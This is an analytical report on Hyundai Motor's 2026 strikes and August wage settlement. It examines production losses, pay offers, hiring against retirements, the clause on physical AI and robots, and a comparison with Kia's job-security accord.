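| 19–20 August | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 21 August | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **Total (15 strikes)** | | **60** | **120** |

The last two columns differ because two shifts use the same production line each day. When each shift strikes for four hours, every worker loses four hours' pay but the line stands still for eight. Over the whole dispute, a worker who joined every strike missed 60 hours, and the company lost 120 hours of production. By 12 August, the union had also refused overtime on four Saturdays, according to 권 (2026), in *현대차 생산 차질 4만여대···노조 추가 파업 단행*. Neither total includes that overtime.

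The plants closed for the summer holiday from 3 to 7 August, and the strikes resumed on 12 August. Two days later Choi Young-il, the company's chief executive, went to the union's office to ask for talks. The union postponed a six-hour strike planned for 18 August so that the negotiators could meet that day, their first meeting in 41 days. Money Today's *Hyundai Motor Union to Proceed with Additional Strikes Starting Tomorrow* (2026) reported that the meeting ended after less than three hours with no date for another.

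The union then held its first full strike in ten years on 21 August. According to *양재동서 피켓 치켜든 3000명에 도로 마비...현대차 노사 갈등 '최고조'* (황, 2026), all of its roughly 39,000 members took part, and 3,000 people with placards stopped traffic near the group's headquarters in Seoul. The union had planned more four-hour strikes for 24 and 25 August, but its rule was to postpone strikes on days of formal bargaining. The negotiators met on the 24th and had a deal by the next morning.

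### What the strikes cost

Estimates of the damage grew with the strikes, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Reported by | What the estimate covers | Vehicles not built | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial News, 23 July | First 36 hours of stopped lines | Not given | 700 billion won |
| 권, 12 August | July strikes and four refused Saturdays | 42,510 | Over 1.8 trillion won |
| Financial News, 25 August | All strikes | 54,000 | See below |
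| 황, 26 August | All strikes | 55,200 | 2.35 trillion won |

The July figure comes from Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Union Confirms Third Partial Strike* (2026), which described it as lost output. The highest total comes from *현대차 파업 대가 '2조3500억원'···작년보다 7.8배 커졌다* (황, 2026). In the English version of its report, Financial News put lost sales for the whole dispute at 20.128 billion won. This is almost certainly a translation error, since it would be less than 400,000 won per car.

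The final counts of 55,200 and 54,000 vehicles are exactly 120 hours multiplied by 460 and 450 vehicles an hour. If the industry calculated them this way, they leave out the Saturday shifts, which the company had included in its estimate of 42,510. At 460 vehicles an hour, the July strikes account for 27,600 of that estimate, leaving almost 15,000 for the four Saturdays. Adding those to the 55,200 would bring the total to about 70,000.

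The won figures measure sales, not profit. Hyundai did not need parts for the cars it didn't build, did not pay the strikers, and could make up some of the lost output later in the year. The estimates also come from the company and its industry, both of which had reason to stress the damage.

Hwang put the 2026 loss at 7.8 times the loss from the 2025 strikes, which implies about 300 billion won for 2025. Lee put the 2025 loss at 400 billion won, which would make the 2026 loss about six times as large.

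In November, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' body, repeated the estimate of 55,200 vehicles and put lost sales at 2.3 trillion won or more, as 최 (2026) reported in *현대차 파업으로 매출손실 2.3조⋯제조업 근로손실일수 45%↑*. It counted 489,190 working days lost to disputes in manufacturing by the end of September, up 45% from a year earlier, although the number of disputes fell from 99 to 88. If every union member at Hyundai struck for all 60 hours, the Hyundai dispute accounts for nearly 300,000 of those days. The federation blamed the longer disputes on demands for a share of profits and did not mention robots in the findings 최 reported.

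Suppliers lost money too. Kim Pil-soo of Daelim University told 설 that a four-hour strike cost 100 billion to 200 billion won in direct production, and that the total loss was at least three or four times higher once the layers of subcontractors were included. An official at one supplier said its workers, who earn about a third of what Hyundai's union members do, had to stay home without pay when Hyundai stopped production.

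### The offers the union rejected

The company changed its pay offer twice in the week before the strikes, then kept it unchanged for almost six weeks of talks and stoppages.

| Date | Rise in monthly base pay | Performance pay and shares | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | 79,000 won | 350% plus 9 million won, 10 shares | None reported |
| By midday on 8 July | Somewhat higher | Somewhat higher performance pay | None reported |
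| 8 July, fifteenth round | 89,000 won | 350% plus 10 million won, 15 shares | None reported |
| 18 August | No new offer | No new offer | Talks on the retirement age and reinstatement |

The union wanted 149,600 won, a performance bonus of 30% of net profit, and a rise in the separate regular bonus from 750% to 800%. It called the second offer an attempt to deceive its members, according to 이데일리. After the third offer, the union said there was no point in bargaining, 이데일리 reported in *현대차 노사 협상 결렬…노조 "교섭 의미 없다" 13일부터 부분파업* (2026).

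In August the company offered to discuss when a later retirement age would take effect, and how pay would fall for older workers, once parliament had changed the law. It also promised to discuss reinstating dismissed workers by the end of the year, after checking what each of them wanted. The union said it could not accept the offer because it included no more money and its proposals on retirement and reinstatement fell short. Money Today reported no union objection about robots.

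The press accounts therefore give no sign that the company changed its position on robots between its July and August offers. The progress on AI came in early July, alongside the pay offers, and the company is not reported to have reversed or added to it by 18 August. However, a journalist summarising a long meeting could have left out an exchange about AI. Lee Jong-cheol also said after the August meeting that the union would go its own way to win its separate demands, one of which concerned AI, though he did not single that one out.

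The company's hints about a compromise also suggest that it did not see robots as the main obstacle. According to 권 (2026), in *현대자동차, 임금협상 접점 없이 또 파업···29~31일 4시간씩 진행*, the company suggested in late July that it might improve its offer on pay and performance bonuses if the union dropped its core demands on reinstatement, the retirement age and the regular bonus. If robots had been the company's main concern, it would presumably have asked the union to drop the AI demand as well.

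Money explains much of the deadlock without reference to robots. The performance bonus the union wanted would have cost 3.1 trillion won, more than the highest estimate of sales lost to the strikes, so management had a strong reason to hold out. At the 20,000 won an hour used in the monthly pay example, 60 hours of striking cost a worker 1.2 million won. The third offer on base pay was 60,600 won a month below the union's demand, so a worker who won the full demand would have needed about 20 months to recover the lost wages. The strikes made more sense as a way to win a larger bonus, or rights that would last for years.

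### Was it a strike over humanoid robots?

During the first week of strikes, several outlets named robots as the cause. Ars Technica's *Fear of humanoid robots spurs human workers to strike* (2026) attributed the breakdown in talks to the plans for humanoid robots. It quoted the Wall Street Journal's description of the strike as "the car industry's first factory stoppage addressing humanoid robots". "Addressing" is more careful than "over", because a strike can address robots among many other things.

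There is good evidence that the union's demand on AI helped drive the strikes. In June, Lee reported that the union was threatening a walkout unless the company accepted the demand. An industry official told him in July that it had made the talks "significantly more complicated" and an early settlement harder (*Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea on verge of strike*, 2026). The union's strike on 15 July was also part of a general strike called by its parent union, whose demands included job guarantees in the transition to AI. On 3 August, 설 still described job security under AI and robots as a core issue. When the strikes ended, AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) listed protection against AI and automation among the strikes' aims, after bonuses and the retirement age.

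The strongest version of the claim, that the union struck to oppose the robots, has weaker support. Yoo (2026) makes it in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* and reports that the union insisted Atlas could not enter a production line "without workers' prior consent". The article dates the start of the strike to 15 July, two days after it began, and does not mention pay. It also quotes a Hyundai official as saying on 13 July that the two sides had agreed to research and discuss "this" matter jointly and that the company had made no decision. Hyundai said nearly the same thing that day about the full monthly salary system, so the official may not have been talking about robots.

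Hyundai disputed that robots drove the strikes. Ars Technica's *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks* (2026) quoted a company statement that the possible use of robots in Korean plants was "not part of the current labor-management discussions". According to the statement, the union's demands concerned compensation, such as wages, bonuses and a later retirement age.

The statement was right about Atlas but left out an agreement from two weeks earlier. Financial News reported that the two sides had agreed to work on job stability and on better conditions for workers when AI arrives. Hyundai had reasons to play down the link between the strike and robots, because a public fight over robots could worry investors who value the company partly as a robot maker. But by saying the strike was about pay, Hyundai also weakened any legal argument that the strike's main aim was to keep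 robots out.

Korean news reports mostly match the company's account of what was holding up a deal. On 8 July, Financial News named the size of the pay rise and the regular bonus as the biggest issues, followed by reinstatement and the retirement age. When it reported the August deal, it again listed the bonus, reinstatement and the retirement age as the disputes that led to the strikes. In July it had described AI as an area where the two sides had found common ground. The union had not won the job guarantee it wanted, but this common ground removed some of the pressure to strike over it.

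Automation could also have shaped the pay demands. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Hyundai Claims Humanoid Robot Plan Is Not Part of Talks*, described some of them as a hedge against AI and robots reducing working hours. This explanation best fits the demand for a full monthly salary system, but the company agreed to a joint study of that system on the day the talks broke down. It fits the main disputed items less well. Reinstating workers dismissed for past union activity is unrelated to robots, Lee Jong-cheol had campaigned for the 800% bonus before the group presented its plans for Atlas, and in 2025 the union had already tried and failed to win a later retirement age.

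The union also struck in 2025, when it had no reported demand on humanoid robots. The 2026 strikes were much longer, perhaps partly because of anger about Atlas. Kim Pil-soo gave another explanation: other unions had learned from a recent bonus settlement at Samsung Electronics that they could win more by fighting to the end. This fits the union's demand for 30% of net profit, which it pursued throughout the dispute.

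On this evidence, the 2026 dispute can reasonably count as the first strike at a carmaker with protection against humanoid robots among its aims. But a concession on robots alone would probably not have ended it. If Hyundai had accepted the AI demand in full on 8 July, its offer would still have been 60,600 won short of the union's demand on base pay and far below the bonus the union wanted. An acceptable pay offer would probably have ended the strikes even without a veto over robots.

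### Leverage over robots in Georgia

A strike in Korea cannot stop Atlas from entering the Metaplant, because the union's members don't work there. The strikes in Ulsan also did not interrupt the group's preparations, including the training centre, which went into full operation a month after the full-day walkout.

The strikes could, however, pressure the company to make promises about its Korean plants. Hyundai told Ars Technica, in a statement quoted by Slashdot, that it would decide on Atlas at sites other than the Metaplant "in dialogue with the employees and workforce representatives at those sites". This does not commit Hyundai to getting their consent, and the union cannot enforce a press statement. But the union could use its power to strike to turn the promise into a contract clause with a notice period and a job guarantee. Such a clause would put little burden on the company in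 the short term, since it has set no date for using Atlas in Korea.

The union has some time to do this, because its members can still stop the lines while robots only sort parts. It should therefore be able to halt production during the 2027 talks much as it did in 2026, so it did not need to settle the robot question in a wage round. Its position would weaken if robots could later keep a line running with a few managers.

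Building more cars in Georgia may reduce the union's leverage sooner than robots do. The strikes reduced production by an estimated 55,200 vehicles, which is less than six weeks of output at the Metaplant's planned 2028 capacity. The Georgia plant could make up for a strike in Korea only if it built the same models and had spare capacity. But each model it adds would reduce the effect of a walkout in Ulsan on U.S. sales, with or without robots.

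Two Korean plants are already losing work to Georgia, according to the union's January statement in the Lokmat Times. A strike at these plants costs Hyundai less than one at a busier plant, because the company can build the missing cars later on lines that would otherwise stand idle. The workers there have the most to fear from production in Georgia but may have the least power to resist it by striking alone. They depend on members at busier plants to stop work with them.

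## What the August settlement says about jobs and robots

The 25 August settlement requires Hyundai to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028 and to keep the union informed about new technology. It does not appear to guarantee anyone's job or limit the use of robots. Retirements will probably outnumber the new hires by at least eight to one, so the company can shrink its Korean workforce by thousands before Atlas arrives, without breaking the deal or laying anyone off.

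### Pay, and two conflicting figures

Monthly base pay rises by 100,000 won, including seniority raises. Members also receive performance pay of 400% of base pay plus 12.7 million won, 15 Hyundai shares and 500,000 won in welfare points, according to Money Today's *Performance bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won* (2026).

The lump sum in the tentative deal was almost certainly 12.7 million won. Lee Yunhwa (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement*, reported that the company had offered 12.2 million won in its fourth proposal and then added 500,000. Reports on the ratified deal give the same total. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), published on the morning of the deal, put the lump sum at 12.5 million won.

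Accounts also differ on whether the negotiators settled at the sixteenth or the seventeenth round. 권 and 황, citing Hyundai, reported the sixteenth. The fifteenth round took place on 8 July, the negotiators met again on 18 August, and the final session began on 24 August. The final session was therefore the seventeenth round, unless Hyundai didn't count the short meeting on 18 August.

The union valued the package at 40.84 million won per member, according to Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). That comes to about 1.6 trillion won for all 39,638 members, roughly half of the 3.1 trillion won that the union's demand for 30% of net profit alone would have cost.

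### What each side has to do

The terms other than pay differ in how precise they are. Some have a number and a date, and others have neither.

| Term | Who must act | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Share progress on new businesses and technologies | Company | No date |
| Respond jointly to changes in the industry | Both | No date |
| Hire 200 technical workers | Company | Second half of 2027 |
| Hire 300 more | Company | 2028 |
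| Apply a later retirement age without wider pay cuts for older workers | Company | When parliament changes the law |
| Withdraw ten asset freezes against the union side | Company | No date reported |
| Discuss the regular bonus again | Both | 2027 bargaining |

Press accounts mention no penalty for failing to meet any of these commitments. South Korea's trade union act sets a fine of up to 10 million won for breaching a collective agreement's terms on certain subjects, including wages, working hours, dismissal and safety. Hiring targets and promises to share information are not among those subjects. The promise about older workers' pay concerns wages, so it may be the easiest of the job-related terms to enforce.

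If Hyundai missed a hiring target, the union could go to court or raise the matter in the next bargaining round. A strike would be riskier, because Korean courts generally expect a union not to strike to change settled terms while the agreement is in force. The union could still demand talks about a new staffing plan that the settlement does not cover.

### The clause on physical AI and robotics

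The two sides agreed that physical AI and robotics are essential to the company's competitiveness and survival. Financial News reported that they considered the introduction of these technologies "unavoidable".

This was a concession by the union, which had said in January that Atlas was unwelcome under any circumstances. But the reported statement does not name Atlas or a Korean plant, so the union can still argue that a particular robot on a particular line is unnecessary. The statement might also help the union in court. If Hyundai cited the January letter to claim that a strike over job transfers was really an attempt to keep robots out, the union could point to its later acceptance of robots in this statement.

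In return, the company promised to be open about its progress on new businesses and technologies. That promise could be valuable from 2028, when Atlas starts work in Georgia. If the union knew how fast the robots worked, how often they broke down and how many people each one replaced, it could estimate the effect on Ulsan before the company proposed anything there. But the reported wording does not specify what information the company must provide, or whether the promise covers overseas plants.

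The promise to share progress also falls short of the prior consultation the union had demanded. Managers could keep the promise by telling the union that robots are on order, even if the union had no chance to influence the order.

The two sides will also discuss productivity, manufacturing competitiveness and adapting to change, according to Money Today's *After a full-scale strike, Hyundai Motor's performance bonus comes to light* (2026). The company could use these talks to ask workers for quicker transfers between lines, and the union could ask for retraining, but neither side has to accept the other's proposals.

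*현대차 임협 111일만 극적 봉합…'파업 손실' 털고 미래차 전환 속도* (함, 2026) describes the deal as significant because it put in writing a joint response to changes in manufacturing. The written promise gives the union grounds to complain if managers withhold information, but it sets no notice period. If Hyundai announced in March 2029 that ten Atlas robots would arrive at an Ulsan warehouse the following Monday, the union could object that this was neither transparent nor joint, but it could not point to a missed deadline. A labour commission asked to interpret the clause would be unlikely to add a notice period.

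The clause's terms, as reported in The Investor, cover information and cooperation but not jobs. The Investor described the clause as an agreement on job security related to AI and robots, which fits what the union had asked for better than what it got.

### 500 hires against about 4,000 retirements

The 500 recruits will be technical workers, Hyundai's term for production staff. Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, reported that they would work on Korean production lines and presented the hiring as a way to ease fears of job losses.

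Whether it eases those fears depends on how many people leave. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor to Hire 500 More for 'Kingsanjik' Next Year* reported in June 2024 that 16,000 employees would retire over the next seven years, an average of nearly 2,300 a year. It also reported that 2,000 a year would reach retirement age by 2030. The table below uses both rates. Its first row covers only the 18 months in which the company has promised to hire, the comparison most favourable to the company.

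| Period | Expected retirements | Promised hires | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 to December 2028 | 3,000 to 3,400 | 500 | −2,500 to −2,900 |
| January 2027 to December 2028 | 4,000 to 4,600 | 500 | −3,500 to −4,100 |

Over the two full years, Hyundai would replace about one in every eight or nine retiring workers, and the workforce would shrink by roughly 1,750 to 2,050 people a year. Union membership fell by 8,896 between July 2021 and August 2026, or about 1,750 a year. On these figures, the settlement would let the decline continue at about the same pace.

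The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The retirement forecast is more than two years old and may include staff outside production. Hyundai could also recruit more people than it has promised, or bring retired workers back on temporary contracts. But the company would have to hire several times the agreed number to close the gap.

Earlier deals provided for more hiring. In 2022 the two sides agreed on 400 technical hires for 2023 and 300 for 2024, the first such recruitment since 2013, as The Korea Times (2022) reported. In 2024 they agreed on 1,100 by 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *Hyundai Motor, labour union agree to hire 1,100 new plant workers* (2024). The August settlement averages 250 hires a year for 2027 and 2028, less than half the rate in the 2024 deal. That number may still rise. The 2024 deal added 500 hires to the 300 already agreed for the following year, and the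 union could seek a similar increase in 2027.

The first 200 recruits will fill what Money Today called "key positions", a term that reports do not define. If it includes people who maintain automated equipment, some of the recruits may help the company run robots and do little to replace retiring assembly workers.

Under the published terms, Hyundai has not agreed to automate more slowly, and the union has not obtained security for any existing job. The terms therefore give little support to an analysis, reported by 권 and 황, that described the deal as a compromise between the pace of factory automation and job security. 함 noted that the hiring promise is politically useful because Hyundai can say that it is creating jobs while it reorganises its plants.

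### Moving workers out of Plant 1 and Line 42

The new recruits will arrive as Hyundai moves many existing workers. The company plans to rebuild Ulsan Plant 1 and another production line, Line 42, and 함 called large-scale redeployment unavoidable. The August reports mention the rebuilding as background to the hiring but don't describe any new rules for the transfers.

Plant 1 workers therefore depend on the separate deal from earlier in the year, which gives them the right to return after the rebuilding. Reports describe no equivalent arrangement for Line 42.

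If the 40-month shutdown of Plant 1 begins with the demolition in September 2027, the plant will reopen around the start of 2031. The group wants Atlas to be assembling components by then. Managers could design the new plant's line around robots, which would be cheaper than changing it afterwards. Workers have a right to return to the new plant, but that right is worth less if the plant has far fewer jobs. The union would need to settle the number of jobs before the company finishes the design, because changing staffing afterwards could mean rebuilding part of the line.

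### A later retirement age, if parliament acts

The company agreed to raise its retirement age, now 60, only if parliament changes the law. English-language reports generally give the new age as 65, but Money Today and 함 mention an extension without giving an age. The new age and how quickly it takes effect will presumably depend on the legislation.

The concession concerns pay, since Hyundai would have to follow a new law on the retirement age anyway. Many Korean companies use a "wage peak" system, which freezes or cuts the pay of older employees in the years before they retire. Hyundai promised not to expand its own system when the retirement age rises. A week earlier, it had wanted to discuss how pay would fall for older workers. 함 also reported that the company would apply the extension "immediately" (즉시), which could help workers if the law gave employers time to prepare.

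If the retirement age rose by one year and everyone affected stayed, about 2,000 workers would keep their jobs for another year. That is four times the number of promised recruits.

The bill would also make robots harder to introduce without conflict. If fewer people retired, fewer of the jobs that Atlas takes over would already be vacant, and the company would have to find other jobs for displaced workers or persuade them to leave. That gives the company a reason to oppose the bill or to install robots later. In August the bill was still before the National Assembly, and Money Today reported that labour conflict could return depending on how fast lawmakers dealt with the bill.

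### Dismissed workers, damages claims and subcontractors

The company agreed to withdraw all ten provisional attachments it had obtained in connection with union activities. A provisional attachment is a court order that freezes assets so they remain available if a claim for damages succeeds. Lee Yunhwa, citing union data, put the total value of the ten attachments at 21.37 billion won.

*현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) reported that Hyundai would end ten cases of damages claims and asset freezes, which suggests that it is giving up the underlying lawsuits too. Herald Economy described the withdrawal in the same way, although some other reports mention only the asset freezes. Either way, the withdrawal covers past disputes and does not stop Hyundai from suing over a future strike against robots if a court would consider that strike unlawful.

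The union got a promise of further talks on reinstating dismissed workers. Lee Yunhwa also reported an agreement on the basic labour rights of indirectly employed workers, but gave no details. This was still a change from June, when the company refused to put subcontract workers' problems on the agenda. Management had also treated reinstatement, the retirement age and the regular bonus as unsuitable for wage talks, according to Money Today, but the final deal addressed all three.

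### Demands and results

The table compares the union's main aims with what it obtained. It includes the January position on robots, although the union does not appear to have repeated it in the wage talks.

| Subject | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, January newsletter | No robot without a labour-management agreement | No veto reported |
| AI and robots, wage demand | Prior consultation; guaranteed jobs and working conditions | Information and a joint response |
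| Hiring | Regular replacement of workers who leave | 500 hires by the end of 2028 |
| Retirement age | Up to 65, in step with the state pension | Extension only if the law changes |
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
| Performance pay | 30% of net profit | 400% plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | Rise from 750% to 800% | New talks in 2027 |
| Full monthly salary | Replacement of hourly pay | Joint study, agreed in July |
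| Dismissed workers | Reinstatement | Further talks |

The union got part of what it asked for on pay. It also got information about AI, but not the employment guarantee that was its central demand on that issue.

Four kinds of protection would restrict Hyundai's use of robots more directly, and none appears in accounts of the deal. A veto would let the union refuse a robot. A ban on layoffs would protect current workers but let the company leave retirees' posts empty. A cap would limit how many robots Hyundai could install, and a list of protected tasks might reserve work such as final inspection for people.

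Several detailed press accounts include none of these provisions, which is strong evidence that the deal does not contain them. Press summaries can leave out minor clauses, but any of these would have been major news, and union leaders would have had every reason to publicise it before the vote. The company must still follow dismissal law and any relevant terms of the existing collective agreement.

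The settlement also has no reported term on production in Georgia, which the union had treated as part of the same grievance in January. Hyundai could move a model from Ulsan to the Metaplant, reducing the work available to union members, without breaking any promise in the table.

### The vote of 31 August

Choi put turnout at 78.63%, or 31,166 members. The deal won 61.55% of those votes, which amounts to support from 48.4% of all members.

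The deal passed with about 3,600 more votes than it needed, but it received some 15,000 fewer votes than the strike had in June. A member could reasonably have supported the strike to put pressure on the company and then the deal because it seemed acceptable after 60 hours without pay.

Members had to accept or reject the whole package, so some may have voted for it because of the money despite disliking the robot clause, and others may have rejected it over the regular bonus. The result therefore gives the company little basis for claiming that union members support Atlas.

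### How the company, the union and critics read the deal

Hyundai emphasised that both sides saw the need for physical AI and robotics, and 이데일리 used that statement as its headline on 25 August. An official also apologised to shareholders, customers and suppliers for the strikes and said the company would concentrate on production and new models.

The union's published estimate was about money. Herald Economy's and Choi's reports on the vote quote no union official on robots. Herald Economy listed the hires, the retirement clause and the end of the damages cases as partial results on the separate demands, but did not mention the AI clause. This fits the strikes, in which robots mattered less than pay and the rights of older and dismissed workers.

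The harshest criticism came from the left. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) accused union leaders of calling limited strikes to contain workers' anger and then accepting a poor deal. It contrasted the 500 hires with the nearly 10,000 jobs it said Hyundai had cut over the past decade, and called the promises on hiring and retirement worthless because they lay in the future.

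The site is largely right to criticize the hiring promise, since 500 recruits would replace only a small share of the workers leaving. But "worthless" goes too far, because the promise sets a number and a deadline, and the company gave up an opportunity to widen pay cuts for older workers. The site also treated the abstentions as a sign of lost faith in the union. That is probably true of some members, but the vote count doesn't separate them from those who were content with the deal or simply didn't vote.

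The site's doubts about the union's valuation of the package deserve more attention. According to the site, the union valued the 2024 deal at more than 50 million won per worker, while a company insider reportedly put it at about 10 million. The two sides may count different things, such as bonuses that workers would have received anyway. Hyundai has not published its own estimate for 2026, so the union's figure of 40.84 million won is a poor measure of what the strikes achieved.

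Money Today objected, more practically, that the settlement had only postponed the issues behind the strikes to 2027. The regular bonus will be negotiated again that year, so negotiators will again have to divide their attention between pay and robots. This could hurt the union if the company offered more money in exchange for a weak clause on robots. It could also help, because a pay dispute would give the union a lawful reason to strike while it pressed for protection against automation.

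### Kia's job-security accord

Kia and its union reached a tentative agreement on 25 August, within hours of Hyundai's. 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, reported that Kia and the union had signed a separate accord on preventing serious accidents and protecting jobs. They promised to respond jointly to the industry's transition and to try to turn stronger competitiveness into stable employment.

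Kia's agreement makes job security an explicit goal, while the reported clause at Hyundai focuses on the need for new technology. This may help Kia's union argue that any discussion of robots has to include their effect on jobs. But the promise is only to make an effort (노력), so if Kia became more competitive and employed fewer people, the company could still say that it had tried.

Kia's union wanted mandatory consultation on new technologies and a guarantee of total employment. 홍's account of the accord includes neither of these, nor a number of new hires. Hyundai's union got weaker language about employment but a hiring target that anyone can check. Neither agreement guarantees a job to an assembly worker worried about Atlas.

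Kia's pay terms were nearly identical to Hyundai's. Its workers also received a 100,000 won rise in base pay and bonuses totalling 400% plus 12.7 million won, along with 47 Kia shares, and they lost no wages to strikes. Hyundai's strikes may still have made a difference, because Kia's negotiators could use Hyundai's settlement as a model. On 20 August, Kia had offered a rise of 98,000 won and bonuses of 400% plus 12 million won.

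Kia's talks reportedly covered both wages and the collective agreement. If so, its union could have sought a lasting rule on robots in 2026, which Hyundai's union probably cannot do until 2027. Kia's union received a promise of effort, which suggests that reopening the collective agreement will not by itself produce a consent rule at Hyundai.

### After ratification

Financial News (2026) reported that Kia later held a signing ceremony for its agreement. Both carmakers had therefore settled before most of the autumn's announcements about robots and American production.

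*Hyundai Motor Company Charts Profit-Driven Growth Roadmap*, Hyundai Motor Group's summary of the carmaker's 2026 investor day, described robotics with Boston Dynamics as moving "toward full deployment by 2028" but did not define full deployment. The group's other documents say Atlas will sort parts at one American plant in 2028 and assemble components only by 2030, so the phrase probably does not mean that robots will be working throughout Hyundai's factories in 2028.

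The same plan would add 500,000 vehicles a year to Hyundai's North American capacity and raise the share of parts it buys locally above 80%. For union members, this may be a more immediate threat than Atlas. The extra capacity could replace exports from Korea, and buying more parts locally could take work from Korean component makers even if Ulsan kept building the same number of cars.

The workers closest to the first robots have less power to bargain over them than Hyundai's Korean workers do. The Investor's *Nonunion workforce and rising employment temper US concerns over 2028 robot rollout* found no organised resistance yet at Hyundai's American factories, which have no union. The company can therefore gain experience with Atlas in Georgia without negotiating an agreement there, then bring evidence about costs and safety to the Korean union. The promise to share information would matter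 most then, because otherwise only the company would know how well the robots had worked.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Hyundai has given the union a first briefing under the August deal, or that the two sides have agreed how often to hold briefings. The settlement's earliest fixed deadline is in the second half of 2027, when the company must hire the first 200 workers. By then the two sides should already be bargaining over the next collective agreement.
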